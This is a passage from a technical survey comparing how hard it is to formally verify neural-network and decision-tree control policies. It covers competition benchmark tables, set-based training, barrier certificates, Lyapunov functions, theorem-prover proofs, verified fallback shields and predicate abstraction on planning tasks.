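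A neural policy can still be verified over a limited time. Wang and colleagues tested a network that steers a drone by choosing from a finite list of actions, over 30 control periods. Only three of the seven tools they compared could handle the jumps between actions. POLAR-Express proved safety in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 961 seconds, while the range-only combination gave no answer after three hours. The starting positions covered a square only 0.025 wide.

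### Neural controllers in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for neural controllers. In 2026, Althoff and colleagues reported results in this category for four tools on twelve benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 units, the quadrotor network three of 64, and the docking network two of 256. Excluding VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the benchmarks contain 15 problems. The table gives the time for each proof in seconds. "Violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and a dash means the report gives no result.

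| Problem | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| TORA, reach a goal (tanh) | 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
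| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Violated |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 20 | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
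| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set | Unknown | – | – |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified 11 of the 15 problems and found violations in two. JuliaReach verified nine and found the same two violations. The report lists CROWN-Reach's unknown result under "Balancing", presumably the cart-pole. immrax solves a different version of each problem, in which the network acts continuously. Its result for attitude control is a violation in the report's table but a proof in the text.

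The number of state variables doesn't reliably predict difficulty. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds but failed on the four-variable docking spacecraft. CROWN-Reach also verified the quadrotor, but needed 58 minutes and 1,024 starting sets. This second proof is useful because Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that CORA's sets for a similar quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed the starting ranges of six variables to a hundredth of their original width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

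In the docking problem, the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes explodes in size. Althoff and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because an exploding set would violate a constant limit too. The size of the starting set probably matters more. In this problem, each starting position coordinate can vary by 36 units, and the starting velocity is also uncertain. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, three tools verified a docking network over 120 periods, but its starting positions varied by only 2 units and its starting velocity was fixed. JuliaReach also verified the 2026 network after the tool's developers halved the range of starting velocities.

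CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers a starting set with each radius cut to 40 per cent. With four variables, that leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original volume. The network must bring the cart and pole almost to rest within eight seconds and keep them there for two more. Each control period lasts 0.02 seconds, so the full ten seconds require 500 evaluations of the network. Althoff and colleagues suspect that these frequent control steps make the analysis less precise. The times are weak evidence about the cart-pole tree, which balances a different pole and only has to stay within limits for 25 periods.

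Neural policies sometimes require splitting, and it was common in this category. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set of the "less robust" double pendulum into 225 parts, and JuliaReach divided that of the first TORA problem into 240. But the developers made these splits once, at the start, to tighten the bounds, so the parts don't keep multiplying as they can with a tree. Computers can also analyse the parts in parallel.

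The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. JuliaReach became faster on several, including the first TORA problem, where its time fell from 232 seconds to 66.

### Training a network for verification

The two navigation networks provide the most informative comparison in the competition. Both steer a simulated robot around a square obstacle to a goal within six seconds. They have the same architecture, plant and requirement, and differ only in training. CORA verified the network with standard training in 412 seconds and the one with robust training in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster.

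The robust network comes from set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) introduced in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) adapted it to control in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the standard method, in which one network chooses the action and a second, the critic, estimates the total future reward. Training adjusts the first network, one state at a time, to raise the critic's estimate.

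Set-based training replaces each state with a small box around it. The algorithm passes the box through the network as a zonotope, much as a verifier would, and obtains a set that contains every action the network might choose in the box. In the simpler of the two versions, training then tries to increase

$$Q(s,c) - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_i \ln w_i$$

Here Q is the critic's estimate for the state s and the action c at the centre of the set, and wᵢ is the width of the set in the i-th component of the action. The box has radius ε, and η sets the weight of the width penalty. The first term rewards good control. The second penalises a wide set, whether the network is steep there or the bounds are loose. Training reduces both steepness and looseness because each makes verification harder.

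Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting networks under up to nine times more noise in the measured state than networks with standard training. They also tried adversarial training, which looks for individual disturbances that cause bad behaviour and trains the network on them. This protected the networks against the attacks used in training but did not improve the performance they could prove.

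The benefit also appears with tools other than CORA, which the same research group develops. In the competition, CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust network and divided the starting set into 25 parts instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network. In tests by Wendl and colleagues, another verifier, NNV, could also verify only the robust network, though it took 32 minutes. The size of the effect depends on the tool, and these times come from a single navigation task.

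Robust training also takes longer and can make policies more cautious. On the navigation task, the simpler version took about twice as long, and the version that also passes sets through the critic took five times as long. One drone with set-based training was the most robust in the tests but reached its goal more slowly.

The two navigation networks show that one network cannot represent all networks in a comparison with trees. A tree verified in 20 seconds on this task would have looked 20 times easier than one network and nine times harder than the other. Preparation affects trees too, and Schilling and colleagues pruned theirs by hand before verifying them. Comparing a pruned tree with an ordinary network would measure the effect of preparation as well as the kind of policy. A fair test would prepare both for verification and report how well each controls the plant.

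Training can flatten a network enough that similar states get similar actions, so the continuity argument applies. A tree always jumps between different actions, but training could give it fewer thresholds or place them in states the plant rarely reaches.

### Networks that act continuously

Most tools assume a fixed control period. Shortening it usually improves control but makes verification harder, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. Halving the period doubles the number of network evaluations in a run of the same length, and each evaluation can add an error. If the network acts continuously, the number of evaluations is infinite, so the period-by-period method no longer works.

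ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network with a piecewise linear model, which applies a different linear law in each region of states, plus enough noise to cover the difference between the model and the network. An ordinary network verifier can check that the noise is large enough, although they found that existing tools struggled with the properties involved. They tested the method on an airplane that taxis using a camera. The model has the form of a switching policy with linear control laws, so they verified the network by turning it into rules. Unlike the actions of the cart-pole tree, neighbouring laws nearly agree at their shared boundary, because both have to stay close to the same continuous network.

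immrax needs no control periods either, and it was the fastest tool on cruise control and on the two TORA problems it solved. But a proof for a network that acts continuously doesn't carry over to one that acts at intervals, or the other way round. In the single-pendulum problem, the pendulum has to come within a range of angles in half a second. The other three tools proved that it does when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. When the same network acts continuously, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late.

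## Proving safety for unlimited time

An analyst can prove safety for unlimited time by computing reachable sets until no new states appear, finding a region that no run can leave, or finding a quantity that falls along every run. Each approach works for both decision trees and neural networks. Finding the region or quantity is usually the hard part, and a switching policy can make it easier or harder.

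The one-variable plant and the two small policies from the previous section show how the approaches differ. Each policy sets the rate of change of x every 0.5 time units. The two-unit network halves x in every period when x is between −1 and 1. The tree outputs −1 if x is above zero and +1 otherwise, so x moves by 0.5 in every period. Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must never reach −0.6 or 0.6.

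### When the reachable set stops growing

Under the network, x lies between −0.25 and 0.25 after one period. These states all belong to the starting set, which the analysis has already covered. Neither the plant nor the policy changes over time, so later periods cannot reach any new states, and the proof is complete. Under the tree, positive states move to between −0.5 and 0, and the others move to between 0 and 0.5. These states also belong to the starting set, so analyzing one period is enough.

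A set of states that has stopped growing in this way is a fixpoint. Schilling and colleagues look for one by comparing the states at the latest control decision with those at all earlier decisions. They compare only at decisions because the future of a state between decisions also depends on which action is still in force. The computed sets may contain states that no real run reaches, so the comparison is valid only if the analysis has followed those states too. Their algorithm does this because it always continues from the whole enclosing set.

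For the cart-pole tree, the check succeeded, which proves that the pole's angle will never exceed 0.06 radians. But the sets stop growing only if one ignores the cart and looks at just the pole's angle and its rate of change. Schilling and colleagues consider this sufficient because the tree never tests the cart's position or velocity. The pole's equations of motion do not contain them either, so the pole's future depends only on its own state and the tree.

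The proof therefore doesn't cover the cart's position. In a simulation that starts with the pole upright and motionless, the tree keeps the pole leaning about 0.009 radians to the left on average. To hold that lean, the cart must keep accelerating to the left at about 9.8 × 0.009, or 0.09. After ten time units, the cart is roughly four units from where it started and still gaining speed, so the tree can balance the pole forever only on an endless track. The standard cart-pole benchmark counts an attempt as failed once the cart is 2.4 units from the centre.

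The fixpoint check does not apply to the drone-steering tree, because the tree's policy follows a timed flight plan. Loose bounds can also prevent the check from finding a fixpoint that exists. For example, if an analysis of the two-unit network keeps only the range of the network's output, the computed set grows in every period, although the real set shrinks.

### Barrier certificates

An analyst who already has a suitable region does not need to compute reachable sets. The region must contain all starting states and no unsafe ones, and a single control period must never lead out of it. It is then an invariant, and every run stays inside it by induction. A barrier certificate describes such a region by a formula. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, look for a function E of the state with these properties:

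- E is positive at every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative at every starting state.
- E never rises from one time step to the next.

For the two-unit network, E = x² − 0.3 works. It is 0.06 at x = 0.6 and larger for greater x, and it is at most −0.05 on the starting set. For x between −1 and 1, E falls by x² − (x/2)² = 0.75x² in each period, which is never negative. Outside that range, the network pushes x towards zero, so E falls there too.

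The tree is safe, but it has no polynomial certificate of this kind. A run that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and −0.3. Since E cannot rise on either step, it must have the same value at both points. Similarly, E(x) = E(x − 0.5) for every x between 0 and 0.5, and a polynomial that satisfies this equation on a whole interval is constant. E therefore cannot be positive at unsafe states and negative at starting states, as a certificate must be.

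Weakening the third condition solves this problem. E may then rise, but it may not go from zero or below to above zero. Under this condition, E = x² − 0.3 works for the tree as well, and verifying it takes one short check for each leaf. E is zero or below when x is between about −0.548 and 0.548. From this region, states with positive x move to between −0.5 and 0.048, and the others move to between −0.048 and 0.5, so all of them stay inside it.

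Zhu and colleagues use the stricter condition because it makes the search easier. The user sets the polynomial's maximum degree, and a solver looks for the coefficients. With this condition, the average of two valid certificates is also valid, so the search is a convex problem, which can be solved efficiently. The solver proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as with 0.75x².

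The choice of degree strongly affects whether the solver finds a certificate in time. For a pendulum with two state variables, it found no certificate of degree 2 within two hours, but it found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For a line of eight cars with 16 variables, it took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and ran out of time at degree 8. A polynomial of degree 4 in 16 variables has up to 4,845 coefficients, and one of degree 8 has up to 735,471.

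### Lyapunov functions

Safety may also require the plant to settle, as when a drone must return to hovering after a gust. A Lyapunov function V proves this. V is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and in every period it falls by at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value. For the two-unit network, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value in each period when x is between −1 and 1, so κ can be 0.75 there.

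The tree has no such function, because none of its actions holds the plant still, so x keeps jumping back and forth across zero. Many switching policies have this problem, including the cart-pole tree, which can only push left or right. One can still prove that every run of these policies enters a small region around the resting state and stays there.

Checking a Lyapunov function has an awkward step, because V may fall only near the resting state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to put the problem into a form that a network verifier accepts. They choose a box B and a level ρ, and write g(x) for the state one period after x. The verifier then has to prove, for every x in the box, that

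$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x)\in B\big)$$

If this holds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and approaches the resting state. The certificate need not hold for states with a higher V, such as those in the corners of the box. The policy, plant and V together form one long expression, which the verifier bounds by branch-and-bound, processing tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. In continuous time, V must fall along the direction of motion, and the motion must point inwards wherever the region with V below ρ touches the edge of the box.

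The same approach covers disturbances. Suppose disturbances add at most ν to V in each period. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν after the next period, which is no more than ρ as long as ν is at most κρ. The same argument applies to every later period, so a controller that pulls the plant back strongly enough keeps V at or below ρ after each period, however long the system runs.

All these conditions concern a single period, so errors do not build up over time and the number of sets does not grow. Once somebody has found the right function, a proof for unlimited time can therefore take less computation than one for 500 periods.

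### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

It is tempting to verify a switching policy one rule at a time. This can fail even if every rule is harmless when applied alone. Take a plant with two state variables and two modes, where each step multiplies the state by one of these matrices:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A₁ turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and A₂ turns (x, y) into (0, 2x). Applying either mode twice in a row gives (0, 0), so each mode on its own brings every state to rest within two steps. But alternating them from (0, 1), starting with A₁, gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16) and so on, with the state growing fourfold every two steps.

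Whether this happens depends on the rule. Suppose the policy applies A₁ when |x| is at least |y|, and A₂ otherwise. After the first step, the same mode applies again, so every run reaches zero within two steps. An equally short and readable policy that keeps the threshold but swaps the two actions produces the run that grows without limit.

A common Lyapunov function is a single function V that falls in every mode. It proves that the system settles under any sequence of switches, whatever rule produces them. When all modes are linear, engineers usually try V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive away from zero. This V falls in mode i exactly when AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite, and standard solvers can search for a P that meets this condition for every mode. A₁ and A₂ have no common Lyapunov function of any form, because some sequences of switches make the state grow.

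Proofs with multiple Lyapunov functions use the switching rule by giving each mode its own function and requiring that no switch raise the value. For the policy that settles, the function can be x² + 5y² where |x| is at least |y|, and 5x² + y² elsewhere. In the first region, the next state is (2y, 0), and its value of 4y² is less than x² + 5y². The same argument holds in the second region by symmetry. The value therefore falls at every step until the state reaches zero, which proves that this policy is stable even though no common Lyapunov function exists.

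This method requires checking every pair of modes that the state can pass between. The drone-steering tree has 89 leaves, which gives up to 7,921 ordered pairs if every leaf has its own function, although many may never occur. A ReLU network on a linear plant has the same problem because it is also a switched linear system, often with far more regions. However, its neighbouring control laws give the same output at their shared boundary, which makes it easier for one function to cover many regions.

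Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether all products of the two stay bounded. The theorem concerns arbitrary switching, where any mode can occur at any step. A decision tree produces only the sequences its rules allow, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but reachability for piecewise affine maps is also undecidable, and that result does apply. The theorem is more relevant when an engineer ignores the rules and assumes arbitrary switching to simplify the analysis. The simplified problem may be no easier than the original, and that system may be unstable when the real one is not.

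### Proofs with a theorem prover

Some rules are written with an invariant in mind. Consider a car at distance d from an obstacle, moving towards it at speed v. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and its controller decides at least once every T seconds. The car can stop in time if 2Bd ≥ v². The controller may accelerate only if this will still be true at the end of the period:

$$2B\left(d-vT-\tfrac12AT^2\right)\ \ge\ (v+AT)^2$$

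At 20 metres per second, with braking B = 5 m/s², maximum acceleration A = 2 m/s² and at most T = 0.1 seconds between control decisions, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The rule allows it to accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away, and otherwise it brakes.

One can prove that braking preserves the invariant by differentiating it instead of solving the equations of motion. While the car brakes, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −B. The quantity 2Bd − v² therefore changes at the rate −2Bv + 2vB = 0, so it cannot become negative. A condition proved in this way is called a differential invariant. While the car accelerates, the quantity falls, but the rule guarantees that it is not negative at the end of the period, so it cannot be negative earlier in the period either.

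KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that André Platzer's group developed at Carnegie Mellon University, checks proofs of this kind. A user writes the controller and the equations of motion as one program, supplies the invariant, and guides the proof where the automatic methods fail. A small core checks every step, so a mistake elsewhere in the tool cannot produce a false proof. The proof covers all values of A, B and T, all starting states that satisfy the invariant, and all moments between decisions. The reachable-set tools in the previous sections prove safety only for one plant with given numbers or ranges.

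Proving safety for unlimited time takes human work. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), Stefan Mitsch and colleagues used a different invariant for each set of assumptions about the robot and its obstacles, such as whether the obstacles can move. Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues applied a related prover to a surgical robot in 2013. They found that the existing control algorithm was unsafe, designed a new one with the help of the logic, and proved it safe. Similar work produced a proof about the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Such papers rarely report working hours, so this effort is hard to compare with the minutes a reachability tool needs.

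Software can propose invariants too. KeYmaera X does this with a generator called Pegasus. In Lemur, which Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska presented in 2024, a language model proposes invariants for ordinary programs and a conventional verifier checks them. That year, Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to propose Lyapunov functions for systems of equations. A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the check does not depend on where the proposal came from.

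An invariant proved for rules can also help verify a network. The car's proof works for any policy that brakes whenever the inequality fails, so if a verifier shows that a network always does this, the network is also safe for unlimited time. Samuel Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turned this idea into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They also had to extend existing network verifiers, which mostly accept only linear conditions, because conditions like the car's contain products and squares. Once the invariant is proved, only a property of the policy is left to check. This is still easier for a tree, but modern tools can often do it for small networks.

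### Certificates learned by networks

If nobody knows a suitable invariant, a second network, V, can learn one. During training, an algorithm samples states and penalises V wherever its value fails to decrease. It also searches for counterexamples by moving states in the direction that worsens the violation. The controller usually learns at the same time, so it can change its behaviour to suit the certificate. A verifier then has to check the result.

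Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for continuous-time plants. Random sampling rarely finds useful states in such problems. For the cart-pole, the region they found where the plant settles filled less than 1 per cent of the training box. Their method therefore picks states from inside and outside the current estimate of this region, and enlarges the box when simulated runs leave it. The final regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods.

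They also extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in the continuous-time condition. On the systems they could verify, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a solver based on the tolerance method of Gao and colleagues. Certificates have become larger and checks faster, but the proof leaves out a small region around the resting state, because the network V is not exactly zero at that state and the condition inevitably fails at some states nearby. The plant enters this region and stays in it, like the plant controlled by the tree, though the region can be much smaller.

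Training still depends on human choices. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training from random initial weights frequently fails for plants with many state variables. Its networks instead start by imitating a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical linear control law that stabilises the plant near its resting state. The method also limits how steep the networks can be, and sets the controller's limit at or slightly above the steepness of the classical law. Li and colleagues avoid starting this way because they think it leads to small regions and makes a method hard to apply to new plants.

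The controllers are also far smaller than the racing network of 2018. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* uses one hidden layer of 32 units for a robot arm with eight state variables. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), the controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane has two layers of width 8, and the Lyapunov function is quadratic. Still, small networks are often enough for such tasks.

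The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests how well general network verifiers can check a learned Lyapunov function V for a drone of the same kind. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen levels. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, each with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT eight, but neither produced a proof. Proving these conditions is therefore feasible, but success still depends heavily on the tool.

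The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so these proofs hold only for the approximation. Applying them to the drone would require bounding the approximation error and including it in the proof. An earlier version of the benchmark, in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), used the nonlinear equations themselves. A counterexample, meaning a state where V fails to fall, refutes the certificate, but the drone may still be stable under the same controller.

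The cersyve benchmark contains learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate must hold in the entire state space under consideration, not just near sampled states. Six of the 12 instances held. Each task has one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, which may explain the even split.

One can train a certificate for a decision tree in the same way. The condition is simpler because each leaf fixes the action, but V is still a network that must be verified, so proving a tree policy safe may still require neural network verification.

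### A verified fallback for a neural policy

An engineer can also leave the network unverified and prove the safety of a simple program that takes over when necessary. Zhu and colleagues start from a trained network and search for a linear control law that imitates it and has a barrier certificate. If no certificate covers all starting states, they look for one that covers a smaller set, then add more laws until the certificates together cover all of them. For a pendulum that may lean at most 23 degrees, this produced a program with three rules of the form "if the state lies in region i, apply linear law i".

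This program is a switching policy, but it is built to avoid the problem with A₁ and A₂. Law 1 keeps the state in region 1. Law 2 applies only in the part of region 2 outside region 1, and it either keeps the state in region 2 or moves it into region 1. The program can therefore switch only to rules higher on the list, so with three rules it switches at most twice.

At run time, a monitor predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state is in one of the proven regions, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action. This combination, called shielding, may switch between network and program at any step. It stays safe because both kinds of action keep the state within the same invariant.

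Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. Four of them show the range of results:

| System | State variables | Failures of the network alone | Rules in the program | Time to find the program | Interventions | Steps to settle, network with fallback | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 65 | 44 | 59 |
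| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight cars in a row | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The fallback prevented every failure. In all 15 systems, the network with a fallback settled faster than the program alone, so the combination keeps most of the performance that the program alone loses. On the oscillator, the program intervened in about 2 per cent of steps, and 74 per cent of these interventions stopped an unsafe action. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 200 to 500 units, but their size did not affect the proof because no part of it concerns the network.

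The proof covers the program, the invariant and the monitor, but only for a simplified model of the plant. Zhu and colleagues replace the continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds, in which the state moves in a straight line at its current rate of change, and they approximate functions such as sines by polynomials. They admit that the straight-line steps can be inaccurate when the plant is strongly nonlinear. The proof doesn't rule out violations that occur between steps or result from the approximation. The model can include bounded disturbances, but Zhu and colleagues propose estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data. A normal distribution is unbounded, so these bounds hold with high probability at best.

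The fallback also has to exist before the network can use it. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces Revel, a method that starts with a hand-written safe policy and improves it along with the network. Revel trains a network to copy the current fallback, then improves the network by reinforcement learning while the fallback guards it. It then distils the improved policy into a new fallback made of linear laws in flat-sided regions, with a new invariant, and repeats the cycle.

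For each action the network proposes, the monitor in Revel uses a worst-case model of the plant to compute the set of possible next states. It allows the action only if the entire set lies inside the invariant. If the model includes everything the plant can do, the system is safe during and after training. In tests on ten control problems, Revel avoided unsafe actions in many cases where standard learning methods did not, and its final policies performed better than those trained with a fixed fallback. Frequent intervention by the fallback slows learning, because the network gets no useful feedback on actions it did not choose.

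Anderson and colleagues chose symbolic fallbacks because Revel has to verify a new policy in every cycle, and they considered it computationally infeasible to verify networks repeatedly. Their choice is practical support for the claim that rules are easier to verify. However, their rules were linear laws chosen to suit the verifier, and a solver may be unable to find an invariant for a tree distilled only to imitate a network as closely as possible.

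## Experiments that verify both kinds of policy on one task

Anderson and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify networks repeatedly, but they did not measure how long it would take. A few other experiments have verified a rule-based policy and a neural one on the same task. The rule-based policy was usually easier to verify, often by a wide margin, but some of that margin came from differences in solvers, training and preparation.

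In a fair comparison, both policies should control the same plant from the same starting states, and the proofs should cover the same property over the same length of time. Both policies should also perform the task about equally well, because a policy that never moves a robot is easy to prove safe. Each should be verified with the best solver for its kind, on the same machine, with the same time limit and equally careful preparation. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

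In an early comparison from 2018, Bastani and colleagues called the verification of trees "orders of magnitude more scalable" than methods that also work for networks. One property they checked was robustness in Pong, or how far the game state can shift before the policy's action changes. For a tree, a small linear program finds the nearest state in each leaf, and the robustness is the distance to the closest leaf with a different action. The result is weak evidence about closed loops today because this property concerns the policy alone and network verifiers have become much faster since 2018.

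### Proving safety for groups of states

Most of the evidence comparing the two kinds of policy directly comes from planning tasks studied by researchers at Saarland University and their partners. In these tasks, the state is a list of numbers, usually integers, and time passes in steps. An action can have several possible outcomes. A policy counts as safe if no run enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal. This property is weaker than the reach-avoid property for the drone because it allows runs that stay safe but never reach the goal.

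The researchers use policy predicate abstraction, which *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applied to neural policies. The method groups states by a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and works out which groups the policy can reach from each group.

Suppose a cart stands at a whole-number position x between 0 and 100 and moves one place per step. It starts at 50 or below and must never reach 100. The policy moves it right if x is below 60, left if x is between 60 and 89, and right again from 90 upwards. The last rule is a mistake, but it never applies because the cart never gets past 60.

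The predicates "x ≤ 50" and "x = 100" give three groups: 0 to 50, 51 to 99, and 100. For each pair of groups, the verifier uses a solver to check whether the policy can move the cart from a state in the first to a state in the second. Position 50 leads to 51, and 99 leads to 100, so there seems to be a path from the starting group to the unsafe one. No real run follows it, because the cart turns back at 60. The verifier tests the path, finds that it is a false alarm, and adds a predicate such as "x ≤ 60". This splits the middle group into 51 to 60 and 61 to 99. No position from 51 to 60 leads to 61 or beyond, so the cart can never reach 100. The proof holds for runs of any length and needs only four groups for 101 positions.

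Each solver query concerns one step of the policy. Vinzent and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over bounded model checking, which encodes a whole run as one formula with a copy of the policy for every step. The method works for any kind of policy, as long as some solver can answer these queries about it.

### Tree ensembles and their neural teachers

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) used this method on networks and on tree ensembles that imitate them. They checked the networks with a solver called Marabou and the ensembles with one called Veritas. Veritas accepts only upper and lower limits on single variables, so they turned all other conditions into extra trees. For the condition y − x = 3, for example, one extra tree subtracts a large penalty from an action's score if x = 1 and y = 3, so that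 the action can't have the highest score for an input with those values. This takes one tree for every forbidden combination of values, which is practical only because most conditions involve few variables.

The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, and storing aircraft parts that arrive on Airbus's Beluga transport planes. In the Beluga task, a state is unsafe if every storage rack is full. In a fourth task, a small robot called Turtlebot must not drive into walls. Its distance sensors give real-valued readings, so the task has infinitely many states.

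For the first three tasks, Jain and colleagues ran each teacher network from 5,000 random starting states and trained tree ensembles on the resulting data. They tried ensembles of 5 to 30 trees with depths of up to 15, and kept those that earned the highest reward in 10,000 simulated runs. They discarded every network and ensemble that entered an unsafe state in simulation, so the results cover only policies that had already appeared safe. Each verification could use at most 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

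The ensembles nearly always chose the same actions as their teachers and earned about the same reward, except in some of the Beluga tasks. They were faster to verify in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. Some ensembles took only seconds to verify, while verification of their teachers timed out after 12 hours.

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller reran the method on the 30 ensembles from the tasks with whole-number states, under the same limits. They compared it with a new method that follows the whole set of reached states step by step. The new method stores this set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that can describe a huge set compactly by merging repeated parts. At each step, its fastest version computes the ensemble's choices only for the states it has just reached.

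| Task | Ensembles | Number of trees | Depth limit | Predicate abstraction | Decision diagrams, fastest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 10 | 5 to 20 | 4 to 8 | 2 to 7 s | 2 to 4 s |
| Six blocks | 4 | 5 to 20 | 8 to 15 | 19 to 3,153 s | 8 to 138 s |
| Eight blocks | 4 | 5 to 30 | 6 to 15 | 12,140 s; three unsolved | 10 s and 1,459 s; two unsolved |
| Transport | 2 | 10 to 20 | 4 to 15 | 1,075 s; one unsolved | 2 s; one unsolved |
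| Transport with an extra input | 4 | 5 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 12 s | 5 to 8 s |
| Beluga | 6 | 5 to 30 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 26 s | Under 1 to 4 s |

Slower versions of the new method solved two more ensembles, leaving only one of the 30 undecided. As with single trees, an ensemble's size doesn't predict verification time well. Two ensembles for six blocks both have 20 trees with a depth limit of 8, but predicate abstraction took 3,153 seconds for one and 58 for the other. The one that took longer also receives information about the cost of actions.

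The Transport ensemble, at 1,075 seconds, was the only one that took longer to verify than its teacher. Schubert and Höller note that this policy is unsafe, and their search found the violation after a single step, in two seconds. The slow result therefore reflects a weakness of predicate abstraction more than a difficulty with the ensemble. Schubert and Höller did not test any networks, so we can't use their faster times to judge how far ahead of networks the ensembles are now.

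When Jain and colleagues replaced Veritas with the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi, verifying the ensembles took at least ten times longer, except on the smallest block-stacking tasks, where Gurobi was about as fast. Much of the ensembles' lead therefore depends on a solver built for ensembles. The networks also had a specialised solver, Marabou, but it is not among the tools that lead the network verification competition today. Nobody has tried those leading tools in this comparison, and they would need adapting to this kind of question.

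The general-purpose model checker nuXmv did better on ensembles than on networks. It verified many of the ensembles for the tasks with whole-number states, and was sometimes better than predicate abstraction. For networks, it succeeded only in finding unsafe runs in Transport. It failed on both kinds of policy for Turtlebot.

On Turtlebot, the ensembles didn't always reproduce their teacher's faults. One teacher was unsafe because it could drive into a wall directly in front of it. The ensembles trained on it turned away at the last step, and the verifier proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. Proving an imitation safe therefore doesn't prove that the original is safe. The verification times are also harder to compare, because the verifier had to find a violation in the teacher but prove that the ensembles had none.

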